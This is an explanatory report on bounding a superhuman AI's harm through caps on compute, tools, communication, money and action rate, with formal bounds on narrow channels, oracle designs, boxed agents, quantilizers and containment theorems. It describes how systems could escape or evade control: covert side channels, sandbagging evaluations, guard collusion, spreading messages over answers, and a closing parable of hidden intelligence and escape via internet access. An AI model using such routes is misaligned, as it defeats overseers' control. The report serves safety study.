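# Limiting compute, actuators and affordances to bound what a superhuman AI can do

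## What can be limited, and what it means for a limit to hold

An AI system affects the world through the machines it runs on, the programs and accounts it can use, and the people who read what it writes. Its operators can limit all of these from outside, by capping how much computation it performs, which tools it can reach, whom it can write to, how much money it can spend and how fast it can act. Researchers call this capability control, and the stricter forms are called boxing, sandboxing and confinement. Much of the appeal of these limits is that they seem to require little understanding of the system, since an operator can count chips and cut cables without knowing how a neural network arrives at its answers. Researchers still disagree about how much protection the limits give when the system is far more intelligent than the people who set them.

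A very capable system might run on 1,000 chips in one building, with no internet connection and no tools except a text channel that carries at most 10,000 characters a day to a small team. Even if the operators do not understand how the system works, they can be sure that each day it performs no more operations than 1,000 chips can perform and sends the team no more than 10,000 characters. It cannot itself move money or open a valve, because nothing connects it to a bank or a valve. These limits hold for any program on those chips, provided that the operators have counted the connections correctly.

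They can be much less sure what the team will do after reading the text, or what the system can discover with a day's computation. They are certain of the amounts of text and computation, but they care about harm. To work out how much harm those amounts allow, they also need facts about people and software, and possibly about how clever the system is.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, doubt that anyone can yet measure how dangerous a system is and set its limits to match. Researchers disagree about which capabilities would let a system escape human control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, and at what level any of them becomes dangerous. Thresholds for single capabilities also tend to miss the danger of several in combination. Stix and colleagues therefore focus on factors outside the model, which operators can inspect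 and change today.

### The kinds of cap

Their work defines an affordance as a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to an AI system, and a permission as an authorisation to use the system's capabilities through an affordance. A system may be able to open a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish. If it has permission to publish but no connection to the site, it can't publish anything. A missing affordance is an absent connection, whereas software or the system's own training has to enforce a missing permission every time the occasion arises.

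An actuator is an affordance through which the system's output changes something outside it. Email servers and laboratory robots are actuators, and so is a person who acts on what the system writes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system on an isolated computer still has some affordances, because it interacts with its operators. The team that works with the system in the building is therefore one of its actuators.

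A cap on training compute limits the total number of operations used to train a model. For example, a treaty could forbid any training run above 10^25 operations. *The AI Regulator's Toolbox*, a catalogue of governance proposals, describes one way to enforce such a cap, using chips that stop working after a certain amount of use until their owner obtains a cryptographic key. A regulator's system could issue these keys automatically to owners who comply.

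Test-time compute is the computation that a trained model uses on a task. An operator might limit it to 100,000 tokens per question, where tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes. This restricts what the model can do, because models often do better when they compute for longer. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) attribute some of the previous year's gains in capability to this effect, which they call "inference-time scaling".

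Limits on tools and actuators determine what the system can reach. In an example from Stix and colleagues, an operator who withholds the ability to create cloud accounts and manage credentials stops the system from allocating computers to itself or raising its own privileges through those abilities. Some tools allow much more than others. Permission to run arbitrary code on a machine lets the system do anything the machine can do, and practically takes the human overseer out of the loop. Internet access is broader still. Bengio and colleagues observe that the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely, so confining a system to online actions does not limit it very much.

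A communication cap limits the channels through which an AI system can receive or send information, and the form that information can take. A severe cap might let the system give only yes-or-no answers to one person.

Money caps are the simplest limits to state, and they can bound losses even when training fails. Stix and colleagues describe a user who told Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, only to find the cheapest option. Operator made the purchase without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before buying. A prepaid card with $20 on it would have limited the direct loss to $20. The card would not have limited what the purchase led to, which hardly matters for groceries but might matter a good deal for other goods.

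Action bandwidth is how much a system can send or do per unit of time. A cap on it, such as twenty orders an hour for a trading system, limits the total and gives people time to react. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns that a system could take all of its harmful actions before its overseers can respond, and a low cap makes that harder.

### Intelligence, affordances and goals

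Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs three properties to pose the dangers of lost control. These are intelligence, the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it; affordances, which determine the range of actions it can take; and goal-directedness, the tendency to prefer some outcomes to others and act on that preference. The theoretical case for limiting affordances rests on their claim that removing any one of the three would deal with most categories of loss-of-control risk.

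Their example is a person with locked-in syndrome, a condition of near-total paralysis. Such a person may be highly intelligent but, on their account, has no affordances and so cannot act on the world. Most real patients, however, can still move their eyes. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid, a seemingly negligible affordance that was enough because he had a patient helper.

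This matters because caps seldom reduce affordances to zero. Bengio and colleagues treat all three properties as matters of degree. If danger requires all three, removing any one eliminates it, but we can't infer from this how much danger remains when one is only reduced. Halving a system's affordances may not halve the danger, and the reduction may change as intelligence grows. More intelligence might make up for fewer affordances, perhaps completely for some harms and not at all for others.

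### Harm ceiling, achieved harm and erosion

Some notation helps to keep this question apart from others. Let B stand for the whole set of caps on a system, and s for an agent's ability. The harm ceiling, H*(B), is the worst expected harm that any agent, however intelligent, could cause under those caps. The achieved harm, H(s, B), is the expected harm that an agent of ability s with harmful aims would in fact cause under them. Since the ceiling covers every possible agent, it cannot be lower than the harm from a particular one:

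H(s, B) ≤ H*(B), for every s.

The ceiling does not depend on s, so it stays the same when a more capable model replaces the old one. Achieved harm can still rise, because a more capable agent may find better uses for the same tools, messages or money. Erosion here means a rise in achieved harm towards the ceiling while the caps stay fixed.

A small example shows both quantities. Suppose a system may send ten guesses at the six-digit code of an account holding $1 million, after which the account locks for good. If a random device chose the code and no information about it has reached the system, ten different guesses succeed with probability 10 in 1,000,000, so the expected loss is $10. Intelligence makes no difference to this figure, so the ceiling is also $10, and an agent that guesses blindly already reaches it.

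Now suppose the owner chose the code and the system has read the owner's letters. An agent that learns nothing about the code from the letters still guesses blindly, and the expected loss is still $10. An agent that uses them to narrow the code to 100 equally likely candidates succeeds one time in ten, for an expected loss of $100,000. If the letters contain enough information for a sufficiently capable agent to work out the code, that agent takes the whole $1 million. The cap on guesses is the same in both versions, and no agent exceeds it.

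People who say that a limit holds may mean that the system stays within it, for example by never making more than ten guesses, or that the harm stays low as the system becomes more able. The limit on the account whose owner picked the code holds in the first sense but not in the second.

Operators who tested both accounts against a blind guesser would see no difference between them. This problem is general because people usually estimate risk from agents they have already seen. Such an estimate at best measures H(s, B) at today's s, not the distance to the ceiling. It can even be too low for today's s. Carlsmith notes that a system might deliberately underperform when evaluators ask it to demonstrate a capability, and that evaluators may not know which capabilities to look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report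 published*, describes an "evaluation gap" between benchmark results and real-world risk, and says it is unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems.

Reasoning about the ceiling avoids this dependence on past agents, but the ceiling is often far higher than anything a real system would do. Nobody knows how to calculate it for a channel that ends in a human reader, because the worst that 10,000 characters a day could cause depends on what the readers might conceivably agree to do.

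### Removing outcomes and limiting the search for them

Some limits reduce the most that a system can do, however intelligent it is. If no actuator connects the system to a chemical plant, directly or through another machine or a person, then none of the system's outputs can open the plant's valves. Indirect connections matter a great deal, though. Removing a robot arm from a laboratory prevents the outcomes that need the arm only if the system cannot get a technician to do the arm's work.

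Compute caps mostly work differently, by making harmful plans harder to find. Bengio and colleagues describe planning as a search for a good strategy among a vast number of possible ones, and they argue that more dangerous plans require more compute. On that view, a system with little compute may never find a harmful plan, even though its tools would be enough to carry it out.

The amount of searching an agent needs depends on how well it searches. Bengio and colleagues contrast a chess program that explicitly works through a tree of possible moves with a neural network trained to propose a move at once. A tight limit on computation per move could cripple the tree search but barely affect the network. They also note that an agent needs only a good enough plan, not the best one, and there may be many of those. How tightly a given number of operations constrains an agent therefore depends on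 the agent's ability.

H*(B) covers every possible program, including one that contains the harmful plan from the start and needs almost no computation to print it. A cap on test-time compute therefore tends to lower H*(B) very little. It still offers protection because real systems do not start out with the plan. The cap does rule out an outcome if every method of achieving it needs more operations than the cap allows, but proofs of this are rare. A cap on training compute is even less direct. It limits s, the ability of the resulting model, only for as long as a given amount of training compute keeps producing the same ability.

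Whether a cap on money or action bandwidth reduces the maximum possible harm depends on the kind of harm. A $500 balance limits theft from that account to $500, but it does not reduce the worst harm that can be done with $50. A limit of one message a day prevents a flood of spam but does little about a harm that takes only one well-chosen message.

### From confinement to option control

The study of such limits began in computer security, with programs that were not considered intelligent. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to prevent it from passing the data to its owner. Lampson wanted confinement to work for any program, so the requirement concerns the ceiling. He listed several ways a program could leak data. It could write to a file that its owner can read, or encode information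 in the bill for its services, which might carry a few bits or tens of bits. It could also vary its load on the machine, so that another program could read a message from the changes in speed. Lampson called routes of this last kind covert channels. They are examples of what this report calls side channels, routes that the designers of a cap did not count. Total isolation would stop the leaks, but Lampson judged it quite impractical, and he saw no rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking the covert channels was too burdensome, he suggested bounding their capacity and accepting some leakage.

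Writers on AI later considered how to confine an intelligent system. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in 1993 that a confined mind running a million times faster than the people holding it would eventually devise helpful-sounding advice that set it free. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but was still potentially dangerous. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then devoted a chapter to the subject and introduced much of its vocabulary. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, lists its main methods as boxing, incentives for cooperation, "stunting" the system's abilities or information, and tripwires that shut it down if it crosses some boundary. Bostrom distinguished these capability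 controls from motivation selection, which tries to give the system acceptable goals. According to a summary published by the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, Bostrom held that either approach had to be in place before a system became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be impossible to constrain.

*When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, an essay by Carlsmith, draws a similar line between option control, which shapes what an AI agent can do, and motivation control, which shapes what it wants. Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI safety focus too much on the extremes of trusting a system with any amount of power and trying to stay safe from one with the worst possible motives. Societies use both kinds of control to prevent crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. H(s, B) belongs to the second extreme because it assumes harmful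 aims. It therefore overstates the expected harm from a system whose motives are tolerable, but it is the relevant quantity when nobody can tell whether the motives are tolerable.

Option control also includes rewarding good behaviour, and monitoring that spots bad behaviour and responds. Carlsmith compares monitoring to the guards in a prison and fixed restrictions to the bars. Caps are fixed restrictions, so they can stop bad behaviour that nobody recognises, whereas monitors have to recognise it first, which is difficult if the AI is much cleverer than they are. The people who set the caps still need to know which routes to block. Carlsmith's main worry about restricting options, that advanced systems may pursue strategies no human could have come up with, therefore applies to caps as much as to monitoring.

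## Mathematical results on narrow channels and containment

Nobody can list in advance all the strategies of a system much cleverer than its operators, so a useful proof has to cover every strategy at once. A one-line proof does this for a sufficiently narrow output channel.

Suppose a system can send its operators one of N fixed messages, with N = 2^n, so that its choice conveys n bits. Let p(m) be the chance of disaster if the operators receive message m, and let r be the chance if they receive a message picked at random from the same menu. Chances are never negative, so the largest of them cannot exceed their sum:

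max p(m) ≤ p(1) + p(2) + … + p(N) = 2^n × r.

The worst n-bit message is therefore at most 2^n times as dangerous as a random one. If a random message has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to disaster, the worst message on a 10-bit channel, which has 1,024 possible messages, has at most about a one-in-a-million chance. With 20 bits, the limit rises to about one in a thousand. With 30 bits, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

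The bound also holds for a system that knows more than the operators, even though p(m) is an average over everything they don't know. Such a system could send message 12 on the one day when message 12 is ruinous. But in any given state of the world, the danger of the worst message is still no more than the sum of the dangers of all the messages, and averaging over the possible states preserves the inequality. Even a system that knew everything about the world could therefore raise the risk to at most 2^n times that of a random message. This limit does not depend on the system's ability s. The same argument, with expected harm in place of the chance of disaster, bounds the harm ceiling H*(B).

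The account with the six-digit code shows that the bound can be exact. There are a million possible guesses, and a random guess succeeds one time in a million. The product is 1, so the bound allows certain success, which an agent that has learned the code achieves.

### What the operators have to get right

The operators must write the menu themselves. If the system composed the 1,024 messages, it could make every one of them dangerous, and a random pick would no longer be a one-in-a-billion risk. If the operators ask the system to explain a message, they must also count its reply as output.

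Anyone calculating the bound must also count side channels. Suppose the system can choose the second within a minute at which its answer appears, and someone reacts to the timing. It then has 60 versions of each message, which adds nearly 6 bits and multiplies the bound by 60. If the system can decline to answer, silence counts as an extra message.

Bits also add up over repeated use. A hundred answers of 10 bits each form a sequence of 1,000 bits, and there are about 10^301 such sequences. In the one-in-a-billion example, the guarantee is lost by the third answer, when the total reaches 30 bits. The guarantee would last much longer if a random next answer carried a one-in-a-billion risk whatever the system had sent before. The risks would then add, and a hundred answers would carry a total risk of at most about one in 10,000. But people remember earlier answers and act on them, and a phrase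 that is meaningless alone may mean a good deal to someone who has read the previous 99 answers.

The value of r is hard to establish. Measuring a one-in-a-billion chance by experiment would take roughly a billion trials, and the readers would have to believe that each random message was the system's considered answer, because they would ignore a message they knew was random. In practice, the operators would have to estimate r from what they know about the readers and the procedures for acting on an answer. The method's main attraction is that they would not have to estimate anything about the system's intelligence.

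Ordinary text is far too wide a channel for this argument. With an alphabet of only 32 symbols, each character carries 5 bits, so six characters use up the 30 bits in the example. At 10,000 characters a day, the channel described earlier carries 50,000 bits. Counting bits therefore can't show that text is safe, but this doesn't mean that text is dangerous. Experiments are needed to find out how much text can influence people.

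### Oracles

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed two question-answering systems for the most pessimistic case they could state. They assumed that the system is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it.

Their low-bandwidth oracle cannot give that output because it can choose only from a short list of answers that the designers know, or strongly suspect, to be safe. In the extreme case, the only answers are "yes" and "no". Designers who want more general answers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Designers who can't vouch for each answer separately can fall back on the counting bound, which requires only an estimate of the average danger.

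Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the oracle must care only about the reward for its next answer. An oracle with longer-term aims might spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. Separate oracles could also do this. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message and share in the result.

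A short answer can also cause harm because people believe it. An oracle rewarded for naming next week's best-performing company may name one whose shares will rise because investors hear the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer does not depend on whether anyone hears it.

Their counterfactual oracle deals with this problem in another way, and it allows answers of any length. On a small random fraction of occasions, called erasure events, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens, compares the outcome with the prediction and pays a reward for accuracy. On all other occasions the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

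R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule that pays best, on average, for reporting the expected value of F. Since the oracle earns something only when nobody reads its answer, it gains nothing by writing an answer that manipulates its readers. Its best policy is to report what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

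Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the profit, so a company on course to make 6 would make 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero in the erasure events but not when people saw the forecasts, because the network was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw them.

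The guarantee requires an automatic judge that the oracle cannot manipulate and questions precise enough for that judge to score. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, the operators must test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. They must not put the same question to a second oracle instead, because the first might predict the world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning.

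The counterfactual oracle's most important limitation is that it is safe only if its sole goal is its reward. Operators can make its channel as wide as they like, so the harm ceiling remains high, and a system with other goals could put anything into the answer. Operators have no way to confirm a trained system's goals as reliably as they can count the entries on a menu.

### An agent in a sealed room

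In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) tried to use physical confinement to remove an AI's incentive to manipulate. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and awards points. Pressing the button that opens the room's only door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps get zero reward. If nobody presses the button, the episode ends at a time limit. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward.

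The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over. By then all the rewards it maximizes are final, so power over the outside world can't increase them. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would hold even for an omniscient agent.

Most of Cohen and colleagues' mathematics goes into closing a gap in the argument. BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise, and it could learn this incorrectly. The operator's award is stored as a number in the computer's memory. BoMAI might conclude that the stored number is what counts, and that it could trick the operator into starting something outside the room that later alters it. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the past data as well as the correct one. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models of the world that need little working memory during an episode.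 A model of events both inside and outside the room should need more memory than a model of the room alone.

"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" proves that BoMAI will eventually settle for good on models in which outside influence earns it nothing, with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty on memory becomes more severe. The proof assumes that the room leaks no information, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that the agent's initial hypotheses include the truth. It also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that makes outside influence worthwhile uses more memory than the true model.

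The memory assumption seems the most doubtful. Cohen and colleagues support it by reporting that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better game-playing agents on a public leaderboard. This is weak evidence for a claim about models of the whole world. The theorem also sets no date by which the agent becomes safe, so it doesn't limit what happens in the episodes before then. Nobody can run the algorithm either, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

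Even in the limit, BoMAI may deceive the operator, because it is rewarded for convincing answers, which need to be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues do not regard this as a dangerous failure, because the agent is not trying to affect the outside world and its operators can keep adjusting their methods, for example by devoting the next episode to the best argument against the last proposal. That seems right about takeover, but it seems to understate the risk of accidents. A faulty design for a drug or a reactor can do harm once the operator takes it out of the room, whether or not the agent was trying to cause that harm.

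### Limiting the choice instead of the menu

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that is limited in how hard it optimises. The designers start with a base distribution D, which assigns probabilities to actions, such as those a human might take in the same position. The agent ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random according to D. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth.

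Cutting the choice to a fraction q can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, gives the example of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected harm is at most ten times that of its base distribution. This limit has the same form as the counting bound. If the base distribution D gives equal weight to 2^n messages and q is 1/2^n, the quantilizer always sends the highest-ranked message, and the factor 1/q is 2^n.

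A 10-bit channel carries no more than 10 bits whatever program is behind it, but a quantilizer's bound holds only if the program chooses in the prescribed way, which operators who don't understand the system cannot check from outside. The quantilizer's advantage is that, at q = 0.1, its bound stays at a factor of ten even with a very large set of actions. It handles repetition no better than the channel does. MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, and ten successive choices at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence 10^10 times as likely as it was under D.

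Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee applies. The agent has an explicit goal, but its designers also care about things the goal leaves out. If the agent's hidden effects on those things can be very bad but only moderately good, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee of any strategy. If the effects can also be arbitrarily good, it gives no guarantee, because the hidden benefits of some actions in the base distribution could mask the hidden harm of others, and the quantilizer might pick out the harmful ones.

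Carey also tested quantilizers on three modified video games, each of which showed the agent a misleading score. Quantilizers earned higher true scores than agents trained to maximise the misleading one. They clearly beat plain imitation of human play in only one game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was the pinball game, the only one to which the guarantee applied.

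### Limits on what a system observes

Operators can also restrict a system's inputs, in the hope that an agent with little information can do little. A theorem by the physicist Hugo Touchette and the engineer Seth Lloyd seems at first to support this. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured control by the reduction of entropy, which is the uncertainty about a system's state in bits. Reducing entropy isn't the whole of control, but an agent that can't narrow down the states a system might end up in can't steer it to a target. They proved that

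C(informed) ≤ C(blind) + I,

where C(informed) is the entropy that a controller removes when it can observe the system, C(blind) is the most that a controller can remove without observing it, and I is the number of bits it learns about the state. One observed bit therefore buys at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Their simplest example is a switch that is on or off with equal probability, and a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. A blind controller achieves nothing, because flipping a random switch leaves it random. A controller that sees the switch can ensure it always ends up off, so one bit of observation removes one bit of uncertainty.

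The theorem is most useful for unstable systems. Suppose that, under every available action, uncertainty about the state grows by at least λ bits per step. A controller then needs at least λ bits of observation per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd worked this out for the logistic map, a simple equation with chaotic behaviour. An input cap below λ bits per step would prevent any controller, however intelligent, from stopping that growth. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to more general convex cost functions, which are somewhat closer to what people mean by harm.

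John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked a similar question about goals. If an agent acts on a randomly chosen goal, the number of bits an onlooker could learn about that goal from the outcome alone can serve as a measure of optimization, or how much the agent has steered the world. Wentworth conjectured that observing k extra bits allows at most k extra bits of optimization, and this holds for the switch.

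The number of bits an agent observes does not, in general, limit how many bits of optimization it gains. In Wentworth's counterexample, an agent can set a million bits of the outcome as it likes, but only if it also supplies a random 50-bit password. Without observing the password, it succeeds about once in 2^50 attempts, which comes to roughly a billionth of a bit of optimization. After observing those 50 bits, it gets the full million.

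A single observed bit can help almost as much. Suppose an agent sends an n-bit number that gets through only if its parity matches a hidden bit, and otherwise arrives as zero. An agent that knows the hidden bit can convey n − 1 bits each time, while one that doesn't can convey only about half as many. The gain from one observed bit grows with n, so no fixed number can cap it. It remains open whether the gain is limited relative to what the agent could do without the observation. The limit can't simply be a doubling, though that seems a natural guess, because in the switch example one observation takes the agent from zero bits to one.

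The lock is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, though it looks like a counterexample to that as well. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines C(blind) as the largest reduction a blind controller can achieve over every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a controller can erase a memory of a million random bits by entering a 50-bit code. If the code is unknown, a blind controller removes about a billionth of a bit on average. But in one possible starting distribution the code is certain, so a blind controller can enter it and remove a million bits. C(blind) is therefore a million bits, and the theorem's limit for an informed controller is a million and fifty, so a controller that reads the code can erase the whole memory without violating the theorem.

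No particular cap on the number of bits a system observes is safe in a world that contains passwords, software flaws and secrets. What the system learned in training also counts as input. Keeping one specific secret from it can still work very well, as with the randomly chosen account code. The counting bound doesn't depend on an input cap because it already assumes that the system knows everything.

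### Measuring affordances without measuring the agent

If knowledge can be worth so much, a measure of what a system could do should not depend on what it happens to know. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced one such measure in 2005 and called it empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions over a given number of steps can convey to what its sensors later register. Formally it is a channel capacity,

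E = max I(A; S′),

where A is the sequence of actions, S′ is the later sensor state, and the maximum is over all possible ways of choosing actions. If every action has a predictable result, E is just the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. An agent that can bring about 1,024 of them has 10 bits of empowerment, and one that ends up in the same state whatever it does has none.

Because E is a maximum, it depends on the actuators and the surroundings but not on how well the agent chooses. This makes it a natural way to compare two sets of affordances, but locks need careful modelling. When an agent faces a password, E is tiny if the modeller averages over all possible passwords, and a million bits if the modeller fixes the actual one. An estimate meant to hold for an agent of any ability has to use the actual password.

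Empowerment also doesn't measure how much the results matter. A system that can set a thousand lamps in any on-off pattern has 1,000 bits of empowerment, while one that can only choose whether to open a dam has one bit. The counting bound at least includes r, which would be large for the dam.

### Containment and the halting problem

The best-known negative result is in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), which proves that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.

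The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a perfect harm-checker existed. For any program T and input I, one could write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation, and then carries out an instruction that harms people. This new program does harm exactly when T stops, so the harm-checker could decide whether T stops on I. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T and I, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

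To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input, and that its language contains at least one instruction that harms people. They define containment as a strategy that stops the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise.

That definition is demanding, because a strategy that blocked every harmful action and some harmless ones would not count, even though operators might be very glad to have it. The theorem rules out an inspector that is right about every program, but not one that approves some programs, rejects others and blocks any it can't decide about. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) similarly prove in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but note that designers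 can still build provably aligned systems from operations that each have their own proof. They would also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. Methods for proving programs correct exist, but they work only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. A superintelligence useful enough to help with epidemics or climate change, they argue, could not fit within such restrictions. That may well be true of methods that analyse the program, but caps do not require anyone to analyse it.

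If a machine's only output is one of two lamps and it cuts its own power after an hour, every program on it will light the first lamp, light the second or light neither. Operators need to judge only these three outcomes, and can do so without reading the code, even though no general method can determine what an arbitrary program would do with unlimited time and memory. The proof also requires an instruction that harms people. The program in the proof can't carry out this second step if the machine has no actuator that could harm people and nobody would do something harmful on seeing a lamp.

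The time limit also matters. Whether a program stops within a fixed number of steps is decidable, since one can run it in isolation for that many steps and see. Getting the answer may take too long to be useful when the program is large and has many possible inputs, but that is a problem of computational hardness, which is separate from the halting theorem.

Particular cases can also be solved even when the general problem cannot. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method for finding them can exist. When the paper was written, the longest known run by a five-state program that eventually stops was 47,176,870 steps, but mathematicians could not rule out a longer one. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that no such program runs for longer.

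## Arguments about strategies nobody foresaw and means nobody supplied

The operators of a machine with two lamps and a timer can list everything it might do. Most useful caps allow much more, such as a text channel to a team of researchers or free use of a laboratory, and no theorem establishes what a far more intelligent system could do with those. Arguments about such caps have therefore relied on analogies, a parable and some simple arithmetic.

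### Strategies that people could not foresee

Carlsmith sums up the traditional doubt about boxing with Bostrom's line "sooner or later, it will out." Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) reproduces remarks in which Bostrom accepted that withholding internet access or robotic arms could be useful in the early stages of building a superintelligent machine. But he did not expect these limits to hold a superintelligence "even for a short time", because it might trick its human gatekeepers.

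Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment largely written by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a fuller account of why a smarter system might get out. Its article *Cognitive uncontainability* begins with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. People who play worse than Deep Blue therefore cannot predict its play in detail, and the same should be true of operators whose system plans better than they do.

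A cap can work even when the AI's actions are unpredictable. Deep Blue's opponents could not foresee its next move, but they knew it would be legal and so could not, for example, take money from anyone's bank account. In tic-tac-toe, a person who knows the basic strategies can draw even against a perfect player. Arbital accepts that such very narrow domains can contain an intelligence greater than ours.

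Real games, however, take place in the real world. *Rich domain*, another Arbital page, calls a domain rich when it is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies, and when we can't easily prove from its known mechanics that some event can't happen. According to *Real is rich*, almost all real problems are like this. A chess player who cares only about winning might annoy the opponent, bribe the referee or switch pieces when nobody is looking. A chess computer might use its own circuits as a radio to reach a nearby wireless network.

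A process with no intelligence behind it has also found a route its designers hadn't considered. *Rich domain* describes an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a clock circuit but instead wired transistors into a radio, which picked up a signal from its surroundings.

People might fail to recognise some strategies even after reading the full plan. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of showing the blueprint of an air conditioner to someone from the 10th century. They would not expect the device to cool a house until they had learned how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can power a compressor. If a system knows facts like these and its operators don't, reading its plans won't protect the operators.

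The same page gives the opposing argument that where people know the laws of a domain well, they can rule some things out for an agent of any intelligence. For example, chemists can be confident that nobody will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. It is unclear how many routes to serious harm run through domains that people understand as well as they do chemistry.

### Generating strategies and detecting them

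Carlsmith distinguishes strategies that people could not have thought of beforehand from strategies that they could not detect while the system was carrying them out. The difference matters because people set caps in advance. They can't design a cap for a strategy they can't think of, although a monitor might still notice it in progress. If they can't detect the strategy either, only a cap that removes something it needs will stop it. For example, unplugging a network cable stops every attack that needs the cable.

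A defender can also lose to an opponent who is no smarter. In Carlsmith's example, one of two equally skilled robbers has to protect a museum's painting while the other tries to steal it. The defender could have thought of any particular theft, but he can't block them all because there are so many possible thefts, and most look innocent until it is too late.

Checking a sample of actions helps little when the system needs only a few bad ones to escape. Carlsmith calculates that if it needs five bad actions and overseers check one action in a thousand, it escapes unobserved about 99.5% of the time. A cap on action bandwidth could reduce the number of actions enough for people to check every one, though they would still have to recognise the bad ones.

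Carlsmith concludes that securing an environment against a superintelligence will probably take superhuman help to anticipate its strategies, recognise them, or both. That help might come from weaker AI systems that people have good reason to trust, with each generation helping to secure the next. Using untrusted systems as guards is much riskier, because they might collude with the system they are guarding in ways people can't detect. Testers also need to be about as capable as the system itself, and even then they could miss a route it would find.

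Carlsmith is therefore most optimistic about restricting systems that are not yet superintelligent. He allows for exceptions where defence has a large natural advantage over attack. Removing an affordance altogether seems a good candidate. Someone can disconnect a cable in a minute, and intelligence alone can't reconnect it. The system has to find another route or persuade someone to plug the cable back in. Carlsmith also thinks partial success is useful, since a system with worse odds of escaping has less reason to try.

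### How much a system could learn from very little

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) tells the story of an escape from the prisoner's point of view. One day the stars begin to flicker, one star each second, in a pattern of bright and dim. After a month and a half, humanity has received 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte. The people in the story are considerably cleverer than us, and they have ten years to study the message before the next one arrives. They work out that it is a picture of a world with different physics, and by the third picture they have a fairly good theory of its laws.

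The humans become reasonably certain that their own universe is a simulation on an alien computer. The aliens who own it are not very bright and think extremely slowly. The humans hide their intelligence, persuade the aliens to give them internet access, break into the network and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the mail. Three alien days after the two sides began to talk, the mixture has assembled itself into tiny machines that the humans control.

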